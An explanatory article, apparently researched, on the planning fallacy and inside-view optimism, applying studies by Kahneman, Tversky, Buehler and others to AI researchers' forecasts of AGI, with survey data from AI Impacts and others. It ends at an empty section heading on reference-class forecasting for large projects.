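# Planning fallacy and inside-view optimism in AI researchers' forecasts of their own field

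## Forecasting one's own task, one's own project and one's own field

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own task will go as planned, even though one knows that most similar tasks ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979, and experimenters have tested it many times since. It is narrower than optimism bias, the general tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence warrants.

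Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) plan experiments and papers much as other people plan their work. Many also forecast the year when AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning that it matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. The planning fallacy may not apply to these forecasts, because predicting when AGI will arrive may be a different kind of estimate from setting a deadline for a paper. If it is the same kind, researchers' forecasts are probably too early, and anyone who relies on them should add some time.

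In at least one well-known case, AI researchers instead overestimated how long progress would take. In 2022 they expected that AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, AI could perhaps do this in 2023 and definitely could by 2024.

### Who controls the work, and what counts as done

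A doctoral student who expects to finish rerunning an older method on new data by Thursday is making a task forecast. She does most of the work herself, can list the steps, and will know on Thursday whether she has finished. If she is late, the cause will probably be something she has seen before, such as a bug or a long wait for computing time.

A project forecast concerns a team's undertaking. For example, OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. A company may set a target to motivate its staff rather than to predict a date, but outsiders tend to read it as a forecast. OpenAI controls the staff and the budget but not whether the research works, and any plan for a system that nobody has built before depends partly on discoveries not yet made. The end point is also less clearly defined than the student's, because OpenAI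 decides what counts as an automated researcher and could meet its date by building a better system or by accepting a weaker one.

A field forecast predicts what a whole research community will achieve, such as when it will develop AGI. Thousands of people in rival companies and universities pursue different ideas, with no common plan and nobody in control. Whether the goal has been reached depends on a definition that most of them had no part in writing.

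The usual explanation of the planning fallacy is that people picture the steps of their plan going as intended and leave out the things that normally interrupt them. Someone forecasting a whole field has no such plan to picture, unless they substitute the plan for their own project. An AGI researcher might well do that, reasoning that their approach needs three more advances and that each will take about a year.

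A field reaches a milestone when its first team does, so a late project does not imply a late field. If five teams each expect to need three years but take four, five, six, seven and eight, the field is only one year later than they forecast, although the slowest team overran by five. If a sixth, uncounted team finishes in two years, the field is a year early even though all five teams were too optimistic about their own work.

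### Early, late and inaccurate forecasts

A forecast is early if its date falls before the event and late if its date falls after it. These terms describe the forecast, not the work, so the planning fallacy produces early forecasts of work that finishes late.

For work with a clear start, the usual measure is the overrun ratio, which is actual time divided by predicted time. A ratio of 1.5 means the work took 50% longer than predicted, and a ratio below 1 means it finished early. The Python forecast had a ratio of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, because researchers in 2022 expected a five-year wait and the actual wait was one or two years.

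Bias and accuracy are separate properties of a set of forecasts. The signed error is the year of the event minus the forecast year, so it is positive when the event happens later than forecast. Bias is the average signed error. Forecasts are more accurate when their average absolute error, which ignores the signs, is smaller. Here are five invented forecasts, all from the start of 2010.

| Milestone | Year in the forecast | Year it happened | Signed error (years) | Overrun ratio |
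|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2012 | 2018 | +6 | 4.0 |
| B | 2014 | 2016 | +2 | 1.5 |
| C | 2016 | 2016 | 0 | 1.0 |
| D | 2018 | 2014 | −4 | 0.5 |
| E | 2020 | 2016 | −4 | 0.6 |

The signed errors add up to zero, so these forecasts have no bias on average. They are still poor, because the absolute errors add up to 16 years, an average of 3.2 years per forecast. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of years would not make them more accurate. The near dates were too early and the far dates too late, so the errors cancel in the sum.

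The overrun ratios average 1.52, even though the predicted waits and the actual waits both total 30 years. A ratio can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero, so one bad overrun (milestone A) pulls the average up. An average ratio above 1 is therefore not enough to show that forecasts are too early on average when errors are measured in years.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

All five milestones have now happened, so the error of each forecast can be measured. At the end of 2014, only D had happened, and its forecast was four years too late. A and B were overdue, so their forecasts were too early, by at least three years and at least one year respectively, but the full errors were still unknown. C and E had not happened and were not yet due, so their forecasts could not be scored. An assessor who counted only the milestones that had happened would have concluded that the forecaster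 leaned late. Including the overdue ones would have given two early forecasts against one late, suggesting the opposite. Both conclusions would have been wrong, because the five forecasts together lean neither way.

Most forecast dates for AGI have not arrived yet. Until 2042, a forecast of AGI in 2042 can be proved wrong only if AGI comes sooner, which would make the forecast too pessimistic. Forecasts of two or three years come due quickly, so they have many more chances to be proved too optimistic. 80,000 Hours judges that the leaders of AI companies have been too optimistic in the past and that researchers in general have been too pessimistic. Some of that difference may arise because company leaders give nearer dates than researchers do, so their forecasts come due sooner.

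These forecasts are also hard to check because most of them are probabilities. A researcher who sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2042 has not predicted that it will come in 2042, and its arrival in 2035 would not prove her wrong. If she is well calibrated, the things she calls 50% likely happen about half the time, but checking that takes many forecasts, and AGI will arrive at most once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of current methods, likewise notes that experts cannot have a track record on AGI itself, whatever they know about AI systems. Any claim that researchers' AGI dates are too early or too late is therefore an inference from forecasts that people have been able to score, about tasks, projects and narrower milestones such as the Python one.

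### Where researchers' dates come from

The longest-running source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest round, for which AI Impacts collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the year by which each round's respondents, taken together, gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving.

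| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, but six years had passed, so the expected wait shrank by eight years. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT. When a project runs behind, its completion date usually moves later, but this date has moved earlier. That shows only that the people who answered in 2024 expect HLMI sooner than those who answered in 2016 did. HLMI has not arrived, so neither group's forecasts can be scored yet.

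Respondents also had to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, as AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes. A war that set research back ten years would therefore delay HLMI without showing that their forecast dates were too early.

The 2042 figure is calculated from many people's answers and may not be a year that any of them gave. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and an analyst then fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. The question also varies, because AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the probability reaches a given level and others for the probability by a given year. According to the 2026 review of forecasting methods, different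 framings of the same question produce substantially different answers.

When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could do every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, which is 56 years later than the 2042 date for every task. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may imagine people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after AI has become better at every task, or that they may not have thought the questions through. The gap matters to anyone who wants to correct these dates, because it is much larger than the nine years that an overrun ratio of 1.5 would add to the 18-year wait for tasks, moving 2042 to 2051.

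The respondents are not a neutral sample either. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (about 10%), of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. It invited authors from six conferences and journals. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2016 and 2022 rounds covered authors from only two conferences, so some of the movement in the dates could come from a change in who answered. The survey team also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less and less at these venues. 80,000 Hours notes that publishing a paper on one type of algorithm does not make someone good at judging trends across a whole field.

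The surveys also cover narrower milestones, which are expected much sooner than HLMI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, the combined forecasts gave several of these milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028. They include an AI system building a payment-processing website from scratch and one producing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician.

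Public statements are a second, less orderly source. Speakers aren't all asked the same question, and those who expect AGI soon may be more likely to speak up. It can also be unclear what a date means. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his co-writers published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI can program autonomously by 2027. In January 2026 a Romanian news report, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, said they had moved that milestone to the early 2030s. Kokotajlo added that their estimates were already somewhat later than 2027 when the scenario came out. The team had given 2027 as the most likely single year, and some members expected a later one. When a forecast has a long tail of much later possibilities, the most likely year usually comes before the year by which the event has a 50% chance of happening, so anyone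 scoring "2027" first has to decide which of the two to score.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of a panel that includes computer scientists, economists and technologists. Because some outcomes are hard to define, the institute has asked panelists to predict what the panel itself will say. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that events most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first presented this figure in its report as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The forecast can be scored in 2030, but only as a prediction of panelists' opinions.

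Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from members of the public with no special knowledge of AI, provides a comparison for the researchers' dates. As of February 2026, its average forecast gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, on a definition that includes robotic skills. However, 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus users are unusually interested in AI.

### Three ways of being close to the work

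Some people say AI researchers are too close to their subject to judge it, and others say that closeness makes them the best judges. Closeness can mean doing the work oneself, having technical knowledge, or having a stake in the result. A university researcher who works on medical images knows how AI systems learn, but she is not trying to build AGI and may gain little if it comes soon. An investor in an AI company has a large stake and perhaps no technical knowledge.

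Each kind of closeness to the field suggests a different error. People who do the work have a plan to picture, so the planning fallacy could apply to them directly. Technical knowledge could make a forecast earlier or later, since experts see both the speed of recent progress and the problems that remain. A stake gives people a reason to hope for an early date and sometimes to announce one. The heads of AI companies are close in more than one sense, which makes their dates hard to interpret. 80,000 Hours notes that they have money to raise and work to promote, but also the best view of the next generation of systems.

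The same problem affects a recent comparison of insiders with the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of US adults and staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic's employees have a stake in AI, and many of them build it and know it well, so the gap fits all three explanations. It also does not show which group is right, because 2030 has not come.

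Separating the explanations requires comparing people who are close to AI research in one way but not in another. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) come closer to this in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than the researchers at the leading companies. Both groups know the technology, so technical knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The remaining explanations are the work they do, their stake in it, and whatever led them to choose one employer over the other.

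## The planning fallacy

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) introduced the planning fallacy with the example of scientists and writers, who tend to underestimate how long a project will take even after missing many earlier schedules. The paper began as a report for the US defence research agency and was published as an article in 1979, the date psychologists usually give for the idea. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wishful thinking explains some cases, but pointed out that people often underestimate even when it is to their disadvantage.

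Their explanation is that people estimate from the steps of their plan and give little thought to how long similar projects took, which psychologists now call taking the inside view. This tends to produce dates that are too early because most plans can go wrong in many ways. A building will open on time only if the materials arrive, nobody goes on strike and the weather stays normal. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be high, and people rarely sense how quickly small risks add up. If ten independent problems each have a 10% chance of delaying a building, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so a builder who sensibly expects to avoid each one will still probably finish late.

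Some planners add extra time to allow for this. Kahneman and Tversky thought the addition is rarely large enough, because people stay close to their original estimate. They proposed a correction based on the outcomes of similar projects instead.

### Knowing that similar projects ran late

A late project shows the planning fallacy only if the person expected to finish on time despite knowing that most similar projects had run late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) gives the example of an academic who carries a full briefcase home every Friday and has never got past the first job or two, but still expects to finish everything this weekend.

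Forecasts can also be too low for other reasons. A builder on her first job may not know that such jobs usually run late. A government that understates the cost of a railway to win approval does not believe its own figure. Neither is an example of the planning fallacy, which requires both a realistic belief about similar projects and an optimistic belief about one's own.

Buehler and colleagues' students did believe that projects usually run late. In a classroom survey, they said they had finished about two-thirds of their earlier projects later than they expected.

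Forecasts that put the arrival of AGI too early would not be enough to show that AI researchers had committed the planning fallacy. The researchers would also need to have known that similar forecasts had usually been too early, and to have treated their own as an exception.

### Theses, essays and bicycle repairs

Psychologists had done little research on the planning fallacy before 1994. In one earlier study, engineers consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul equipment in power stations, but they had made their estimates as a group. Buehler and colleagues wanted to know how well individuals predict how long their own work will take, so they ran five studies with psychology students.

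The first study followed 37 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing their honours theses. On average, they predicted that they would submit in 33.9 days but took 55.5 days, about 1.6 times as long. Only 29.7% submitted by the date they had predicted. The averages exclude four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so the full overrun was larger.

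The researchers also asked each student to predict when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, a week less than the students took, although a gap that size could be due to chance in such a small group. Fewer than half of the students had submitted by their worst-case date, although nearly all should have if the predictions were realistic.

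A thesis is a large and unfamiliar job, so the next study covered ordinary tasks. The researchers asked 104 students to name two tasks they meant to finish within a week, one for school and one not, such as fixing a bicycle or writing to a friend. On average, students predicted 5.8 days for the schoolwork and took 10.7, and predicted 5.0 days for the other tasks and took 9.2. The students reported their own completion times, which are less reliable than the submission dates of the theses.

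To test whether students were naming early dates to look efficient, the researchers told some of them in advance that they would compare the predictions with the results. These students were just as optimistic as the rest.

On average, the students gave themselves a 74% chance of finishing the schoolwork by their predicted dates, and 37% of them did. Their confidence helps to rule out the possibility that they were naming the single most likely day. Because a few delays are very long, someone who does that will usually be late more than half of the time without having made a mistake, but would not claim a 74% chance of finishing by that day.

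Much of the lateness came from deadlines. The 62 students who had a deadline for their schoolwork had 12.9 days on average to finish it. They predicted that they would take 5.9 days and took 11.0, though most still met the deadline. Nobody has set the AI research community a deadline for AGI, so deadlines probably don't explain early forecasts for the whole field, though they could for a researcher who is writing a conference paper.

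### What people think about when they predict

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation implies that people estimating a finishing date think about their plan and overlook their past experience. To check this, Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to say every thought aloud while they predicted when they would finish a school project. Sixty-seven of the tape recordings were clear enough to use.

About 71% of the students' thoughts were about plans for the project, such as when they would type it up. Only 3% were about problems that might come up. Another 7% were about past experience, mostly earlier successes. The students predicted they would finish in 6.0 days and took 7.1, a smaller overrun than in the other studies.

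These results fit the explanation but do not prove it. Students who finished on time did not mention the past significantly more often than those who were late, but so few mentioned it at all that a difference would have been hard to detect. People may also leave out some of what influences them. The students' predictions followed their deadlines closely, yet only 15% of their thoughts mentioned a deadline.

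The researchers also wanted to know why people do not learn from being late. They asked the same students to explain one occasion when they had finished a project late and one when a friend had. Independent raters judged the causes students gave for their own lateness to be more temporary and more specific to that project than the causes they gave for a friend's. Someone might blame a wasted weekend on a visit from their in-laws and expect next weekend to go well because the in-laws will be away. However, the students chose which occasions to describe, so they may have picked ones that really were unusual.

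### Linking past experience to the present task

In their fourth study, Buehler and colleagues tried to change what people think about when they predict. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. Before predicting, one group recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A second group did the same, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they completed it as far ahead of the deadline as usual, and described a plausible way that could happen. A control group predicted first and recalled afterwards.

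Recalling past experience alone made almost no difference. The control group predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, and the group that only recalled predicted 5.3 and took 6.3. Students who connected their experience to the present task predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, so their predictions were accurate on average. Of this group, 60% finished by their predicted date, compared with 29% of the control group. The extra questions lengthened students' predictions but barely changed how long they took.

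It is less clear why the extra questions helped. Only 12.5% of the students who answered them mentioned past experience when they listed their thoughts, and their predictions were not related to their own usual finishing times. Imagining a slower route to finishing might have made them more cautious even if they did not think about the past. The researchers could not rule this out because they had no group that only imagined a slower route.

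The students would also have been wrong if they had predicted the same timing they remembered from past assignments. They remembered finishing similar assignments about a day before the deadline, but this time they finished almost three days before a one-week deadline and about five days before a two-week one. Past cases improve a forecast only if people remember them correctly and the new case resembles them.

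### Doers and observers

People often seem to predict other people's lateness better than their own. In the last of the five studies, Buehler and colleagues asked 123 new students to predict when someone else would finish the computer tutorial. Each observer was told about one person from the control group, including that person's deadline and predicted finishing time. Some observers also read the person's thoughts about the assignment, some read how early the person usually finished such work, and some read both.

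The doers predicted 5.5 days on average and the observers predicted 8.5. The actual figure was 6.8, so the doers' prediction was 1.3 days too low and the observers' was 1.7 days too high. An outsider can be right that the person doing the work is too optimistic and still give a less accurate estimate.

Nearly half of the observers (48%) mentioned the doer's past record, compared with 2.4% of the doers, and observers were about four times as likely to mention possible problems. Use of past experience explains only part of the difference in predictions, because observers who saw only the doer's thoughts still predicted 8.0 days. The researchers suggest that doers were working out how to finish, while observers were judging whether the doer's prediction was believable.

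The observers were also psychology students and could understand the assignment as well as the doers, so technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap. Unlike the observers, the doers had a plan of their own and a reason to hope they would finish early. An AI researcher who forecasts what rival laboratories will do is more like an observer than a doer, even if she knows the technology well.

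Buehler and colleagues did not expect observers always to predict that a project will finish later than it does. If a project takes longer than the person's earlier ones, an observer who relies on those earlier projects will predict too early a finish.

### Less bias without more accuracy

Summaries of this research often report the bias but leave out that removing it did not make the predictions more accurate, and that the predictions contained useful information even when they were biased. The table gives both results for the studies that measured them. The average miss is the average absolute error in days. The correlation is 1 when predictions and outcomes line up perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

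| Predictions | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss (days) | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis, best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 22.6 | 0.77 |
| Thesis, worst case | 48.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 | 0.72 |
| Schoolwork | 5.8 | 10.7 | 5.6 | 0.36 |
| Other tasks | 5.0 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 0.48 |
| Tutorial, control group | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 0.60 |
| Tutorial, experience linked to task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 0.75 |
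| Tutorial, observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

The predictions of students who linked their experience to the tutorial had almost no bias, but they were off by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 in the control group. The worst-case thesis dates were much less biased than the best estimates but were off by about the same amount. In both cases, the more cautious predictions were more accurate for people who would otherwise have been very late and less accurate for people who would have finished on time. Buehler and colleagues concluded that their methods did not give people better insight into their own particular task.

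Removing the bias can still be worthwhile. An employer who has promised a product to a customer may care much more about avoiding a long delay than about the average forecast error, and would accept a few projects finishing early in return.

Students who predicted later dates tended to finish later. The correlation was as high as 0.81 in the study where students thought aloud, but only 0.36 for schoolwork. Different deadlines could explain some of this pattern, since a student with two weeks will predict a later date and finish later than a student with one. But in the tutorial study, the correlation averaged 0.66 even among students who had the same deadline and answered the same questions. If AI researchers' forecasts are similar, researchers could put milestones in roughly the right order but date all of them too early.

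### How optimism bias differs

Optimism bias is about good and bad outcomes in general rather than plans. In the best-known study of it, published in 1980, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked students to compare their own chances of various events with those of their classmates. On average, the students thought they were more likely than others to have good experiences, such as owning a home, and less likely to have bad ones, such as a heart attack.

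In 2011 the psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that people with no bias at all could give the same answers. Suppose that 5% of people will get a disease and that everyone knows whether they will get it. Each person rates their own risk on a scale from −3 (much lower than average) to +3 (much higher). The 95% who will stay healthy correctly answer −3 and the rest correctly answer +3, so the average is −2.7. The group looks extremely optimistic although nobody has made a mistake. This happens because the scale is too narrow to show that the unlucky people's risk is 20 times the average.

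This criticism does not apply to the evidence for the planning fallacy, because Buehler and colleagues compared each student's prediction with the date that student finished and did not ask how the student compared with an average person.

Optimism bias and the planning fallacy could also affect AGI forecasts differently. Optimism bias would lead a researcher who hopes for AGI to expect it sooner than the evidence warrants, and one who fears AGI to expect it later. The planning fallacy would lead both to expect it too soon, if they were forecasting from a plan to build it.

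If general optimism caused the planning fallacy, the most optimistic people should make the most optimistic predictions. Jørgensen and Faugli tested this in *Prediction of Overoptimistic Predictions*, because a link might let software companies use a questionnaire to choose realistic estimators. They measured the general optimism of 25 software engineering students and asked them to predict their exam mark. Early in the semester, 14 students predicted a better mark than they received and only three predicted a worse one. The students' optimism scores had no clear relation to these errors, and the student with the most pessimistic score predicted an A but got a D.

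They also asked 14 senior project managers at a Norwegian company to estimate the work that a real software project would need. Managers with higher optimism scores gave slightly lower estimates, but the correlation was only −0.17 and could easily be due to chance. With so few managers, a correlation would need to be stronger than about ±0.5 to be statistically significant. The project was unfinished, so the researchers could not test whether optimism was related to errors in the estimates.

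Other personality traits may not matter much either. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Buehler writes that conscientious people often finish well before procrastinators, but that both typically underestimate how long they will take.

The exam predictions also changed over time. A few days after the exam, before the results came out, six students overestimated their mark and nine underestimated it. Jørgensen and Faugli suggest that students may use optimism to motivate themselves early in the semester, when they can still work harder, and lower their expectations later to avoid disappointment. The students may also have had a better idea by then of how they had done.

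### Whether people remember durations correctly

On the inside-view account, people commit the planning fallacy because they fail to use past experience. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) argue instead, in *The broad applicability of memory bias*, that people underestimate future tasks because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were. Someone who remembers a three-hour job as a two-hour job will predict two hours next time, even if she consults her memory carefully.

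Roy and colleagues were replying to Griffin and Buehler, who had defended the older explanation. As Roy and colleagues describe it, Griffin and Buehler's main point was that their own theory makes no prediction for many of the tasks on which the memory explanation seems to do better, so it cannot fail on them. Roy and colleagues answered that they had never claimed that only one theory could be right. They argued that ignoring memories cannot be the whole explanation if the memories are themselves wrong, but that underestimation probably has several causes and both accounts can be true.

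Experiments give the memory explanation some support. Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, found that people's estimates of past and future durations had similar errors, and that the tendency to underestimate disappeared when the task was new. The memory explanation predicts this, because people have no memory of a new task to get wrong. The inside view explains it less well, since people can imagine an untroubled plan for a new task too.

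If wrong memories cause the error, correct information should reduce it. *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008) tested this in three experiments. In two, researchers told college students how long they had taken on a task, either counting paper or writing an essay, before the students predicted their time on a similar one. In the third, people at places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades learned how long other people took on average. Predictions became more accurate in all three.

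The tutorial study had removed bias without improving accuracy. The difference may be because Roy and colleagues gave people measured times, while the students who did the tutorial had to rely on memory. But measured times may not always help. In other experiments, telling people how long their previous task took did not reduce their bias, although people who repeated the same task were less biased than people who switched to a different one.

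Misremembering the past does not fully explain the planning fallacy either. The students who did the tutorial correctly remembered that they usually finished just before the deadline, but still predicted that they would finish days earlier.

The two explanations have different implications for AGI forecasts. Nobody has built AGI, so nobody can misremember how long it took. On the memory account, AGI forecasts should therefore lack this source of error, although it could still affect forecasts of more routine work, such as training another model. On the inside-view account, a researcher could be too optimistic about something new if she had a plan for it.

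### Working time and finishing dates

Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting one to fifteen minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks shorter than two minutes and underestimate that of long ones, both when they remembered a task and when they predicted one. Psychologists call the pattern for remembered tasks Vierordt's law, after a study from 1868.

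These are estimates of working time, the time someone spends on the task itself, whereas the studies of theses and schoolwork measured when people finished. The computer tutorial took about an hour of work, but students finished it almost a week after they received it. They spent the rest of the week on other things, including other courses and probably some procrastination.

Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, say that people are more prone to optimism about finishing dates than about working time, and that people who underestimate when they will finish do not necessarily underestimate how long the work will take. They cite *From Origami to Software Development*, a review by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012) of studies from psychology, engineering and management. For example, a student can be right that an essay needs six hours of work and wrong that she will hand it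 in on Tuesday. AI researchers' forecasts of when AGI will arrive are predictions of finishing dates, so they depend on delays in funding or chip supply as well as on how much research remains.

### Changing the plan

Changing how people plan might make their predictions more accurate. Wiese and colleagues tested backward planning, in which people start from the finished task and list the steps in reverse order. In one of their four experiments, 232 students wrote down what they would do, and when, to get ready for an imagined dinner date at 8 p.m. Some worked forwards from 2 p.m. and others worked backwards from 8 p.m. In all four experiments, people who planned backwards predicted later finishing times than people who planned forwards or chose their own order. Only one experiment also recorded when people finished, and in that one the backward planners' predictions were less biased.

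The researchers' questionnaires suggest that backward planning may draw attention to obstacles and interruptions. Other ways of doing this have had mixed results. In the earlier studies that Wiese and colleagues review, breaking a task into smaller parts made predictions more realistic in some experiments and had no effect in others. Asking people what could go wrong also works only some of the time, perhaps because they want to finish early and dismiss the problems they have just listed. Asking for a detailed, concrete plan can even increase optimism. A forecaster who divides the path to AGI into many careful steps may therefore not arrive at a more realistic date.

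Planning in a group may also increase optimism. The British Psychological Society describes a 2005 study by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin in which people who estimated completion times as a group thought more about positive factors, such as their own skill and their team-mates' apparent ability. The researchers advised organisations to collect individual forecasts and combine them rather than set a date through group discussion.

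People's confidence in an estimate may be a poor guide to how good it is. Lorko, Servatka and Zhang found that people's confidence in their duration estimates did not change with the amount or quality of the information they had received beforehand.

Forecasters can use historical data instead of the plan, and Buehler's SPSP summary reports that this has made forecasts of large construction projects more accurate. Wiese and colleagues point out that people can rarely identify a set of comparable projects easily, which makes this approach less useful for unusual projects.

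## The inside view, the outside view and reference-class forecasting

The alternative to the inside view is the outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Tversky made this distinction in 1977, calling the two approaches internal and external, and Kahneman later illustrated it with a committee he had served on.

### Kahneman's curriculum committee

In 1976, Kahneman was on a team writing a course on judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how many months the team would need to complete a draft for the Ministry of Education. The estimates, including his own, ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), and the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces it.

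Kahneman asked one member of the team, an expert in developing curricula, to recall other teams that had started from nothing and to say how long they had taken to finish from the same stage. The expert said about 40% had given up. Of the others, he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average in resources and potential.

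Nobody on the team disputed this or acted on it. They stopped discussing the forecast and finished about eight years later, taking 3.2 to 5.3 times as long as they had estimated. According to the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), schools rarely used the result.

The expert had made two very different forecasts in the same meeting, a written one based on the team's plan and a spoken one based on what had happened to other teams. He already knew about those teams but did not use the knowledge until Kahneman asked. The written question also left no way to forecast that the team would give up, because it asked for a number of months.

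The story illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it. It concerns a single project, and Kahneman might not have told it if the team had finished in two years. When he retold it in the McKinsey Quarterly, he accepted that the expert's informal survey did not meet scientific standards. The expert may also have misremembered how long the other teams took.

### Correcting an estimate in five steps

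A forecaster who takes the outside view can still use the details of the case. Kahneman and Tversky wanted forecasters to combine the details with the record of similar cases, and to rely on the details only as far as they help predict the outcome. Their main example is a publisher estimating how many copies a new book will sell.

An editor who thinks a novel is better than 95% of others will probably predict that its sales will also be in the top 5%. But sales are hard to predict from a manuscript, so the best guess is somewhere between the top 5% and the average. Kahneman and Tversky proposed five steps for making this estimate.

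1. Choose a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar to this one.
2. Find the average outcome in the class and how widely the outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case.
4. Estimate the predictability, which is the correlation between forecasts of this kind and what happens.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, using the formula below.

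corrected estimate = class average + predictability × (intuitive estimate − class average)

The fourth step, estimating predictability, is difficult without a record of past forecasts. Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking how often the editor could correctly say which of two novels would sell more copies. Doubling that proportion and subtracting 1 gives a rough value for predictability. An editor who is right half the time does no better than guessing and scores 0, and one who is right 75% of the time scores 0.5.

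Suppose novels in the class sell 4,000 copies on average and the editor expects this one to sell 12,000. The table shows the corrected estimate at three levels of predictability. It also applies the formula to the curriculum, using a class average of 8.5 years (the middle of the expert's range) and an intuitive estimate of two years (the middle of the team's range).

| Predictability | Sales of the novel | Time to finish the curriculum |
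|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 copies | 8.5 years |
| 0.5 | 8,000 copies | 5.25 years |
| 1 | 12,000 copies | 2 years |

The publisher should expect average sales if the editor's opinion has no predictive value, and should accept the editor's estimate unchanged if it is always right. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, the editor ranks 80% of pairs of books correctly, which gives a predictability of 0.6 and a corrected estimate of 8,800 copies.

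The formula does less well on the curriculum. With a predictability of 0.5, it gives 5.25 years, almost three years too short. The formula corrects people who exaggerate the differences between cases, such as the editor who expects a good novel to sell extremely well, but it only partly corrects a group whose estimates are all too low. To use it properly, the expert should have first ranked his team against the others. He thought it was slightly below average, so his intuitive estimate should have been a little over 8.5 years, and the formula would have left it close to that.

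Kahneman and Tversky also suggested changing the quantity that people forecast. The development costs of two technologies may be impossible to compare, but their percentage cost overruns are easier to compare, because planners in both fields may be unrealistic in similar ways.

### How wide the range should be

A forecast should also include a range of likely outcomes, and people usually make it too narrow. If people are 98% sure of their ranges, about 2% of the actual figures should fall outside them. In the studies Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, more than 25% typically did.

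They again recommended starting from the reference class. Under standard statistical assumptions, the width of the range for one case should equal the width for the whole class multiplied by √(1 − predictability²). With a predictability of 0.4, this factor is 0.92, so knowing the details of the case narrows the range by only 8%.

Weather forecasters are much better than most people at judging how confident to be about the next day's temperature. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was because they make the same kind of forecast repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right.

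One objection to the five-step method is that it will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky replied that a forecaster who wants to catch a few exceptional cases will wrongly label many ordinary ones as exceptional. This is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of books, but it is less helpful to someone forecasting a single event that may be exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky also warned that nobody had systematically tested the procedure.

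### Reference-class forecasting for large projects

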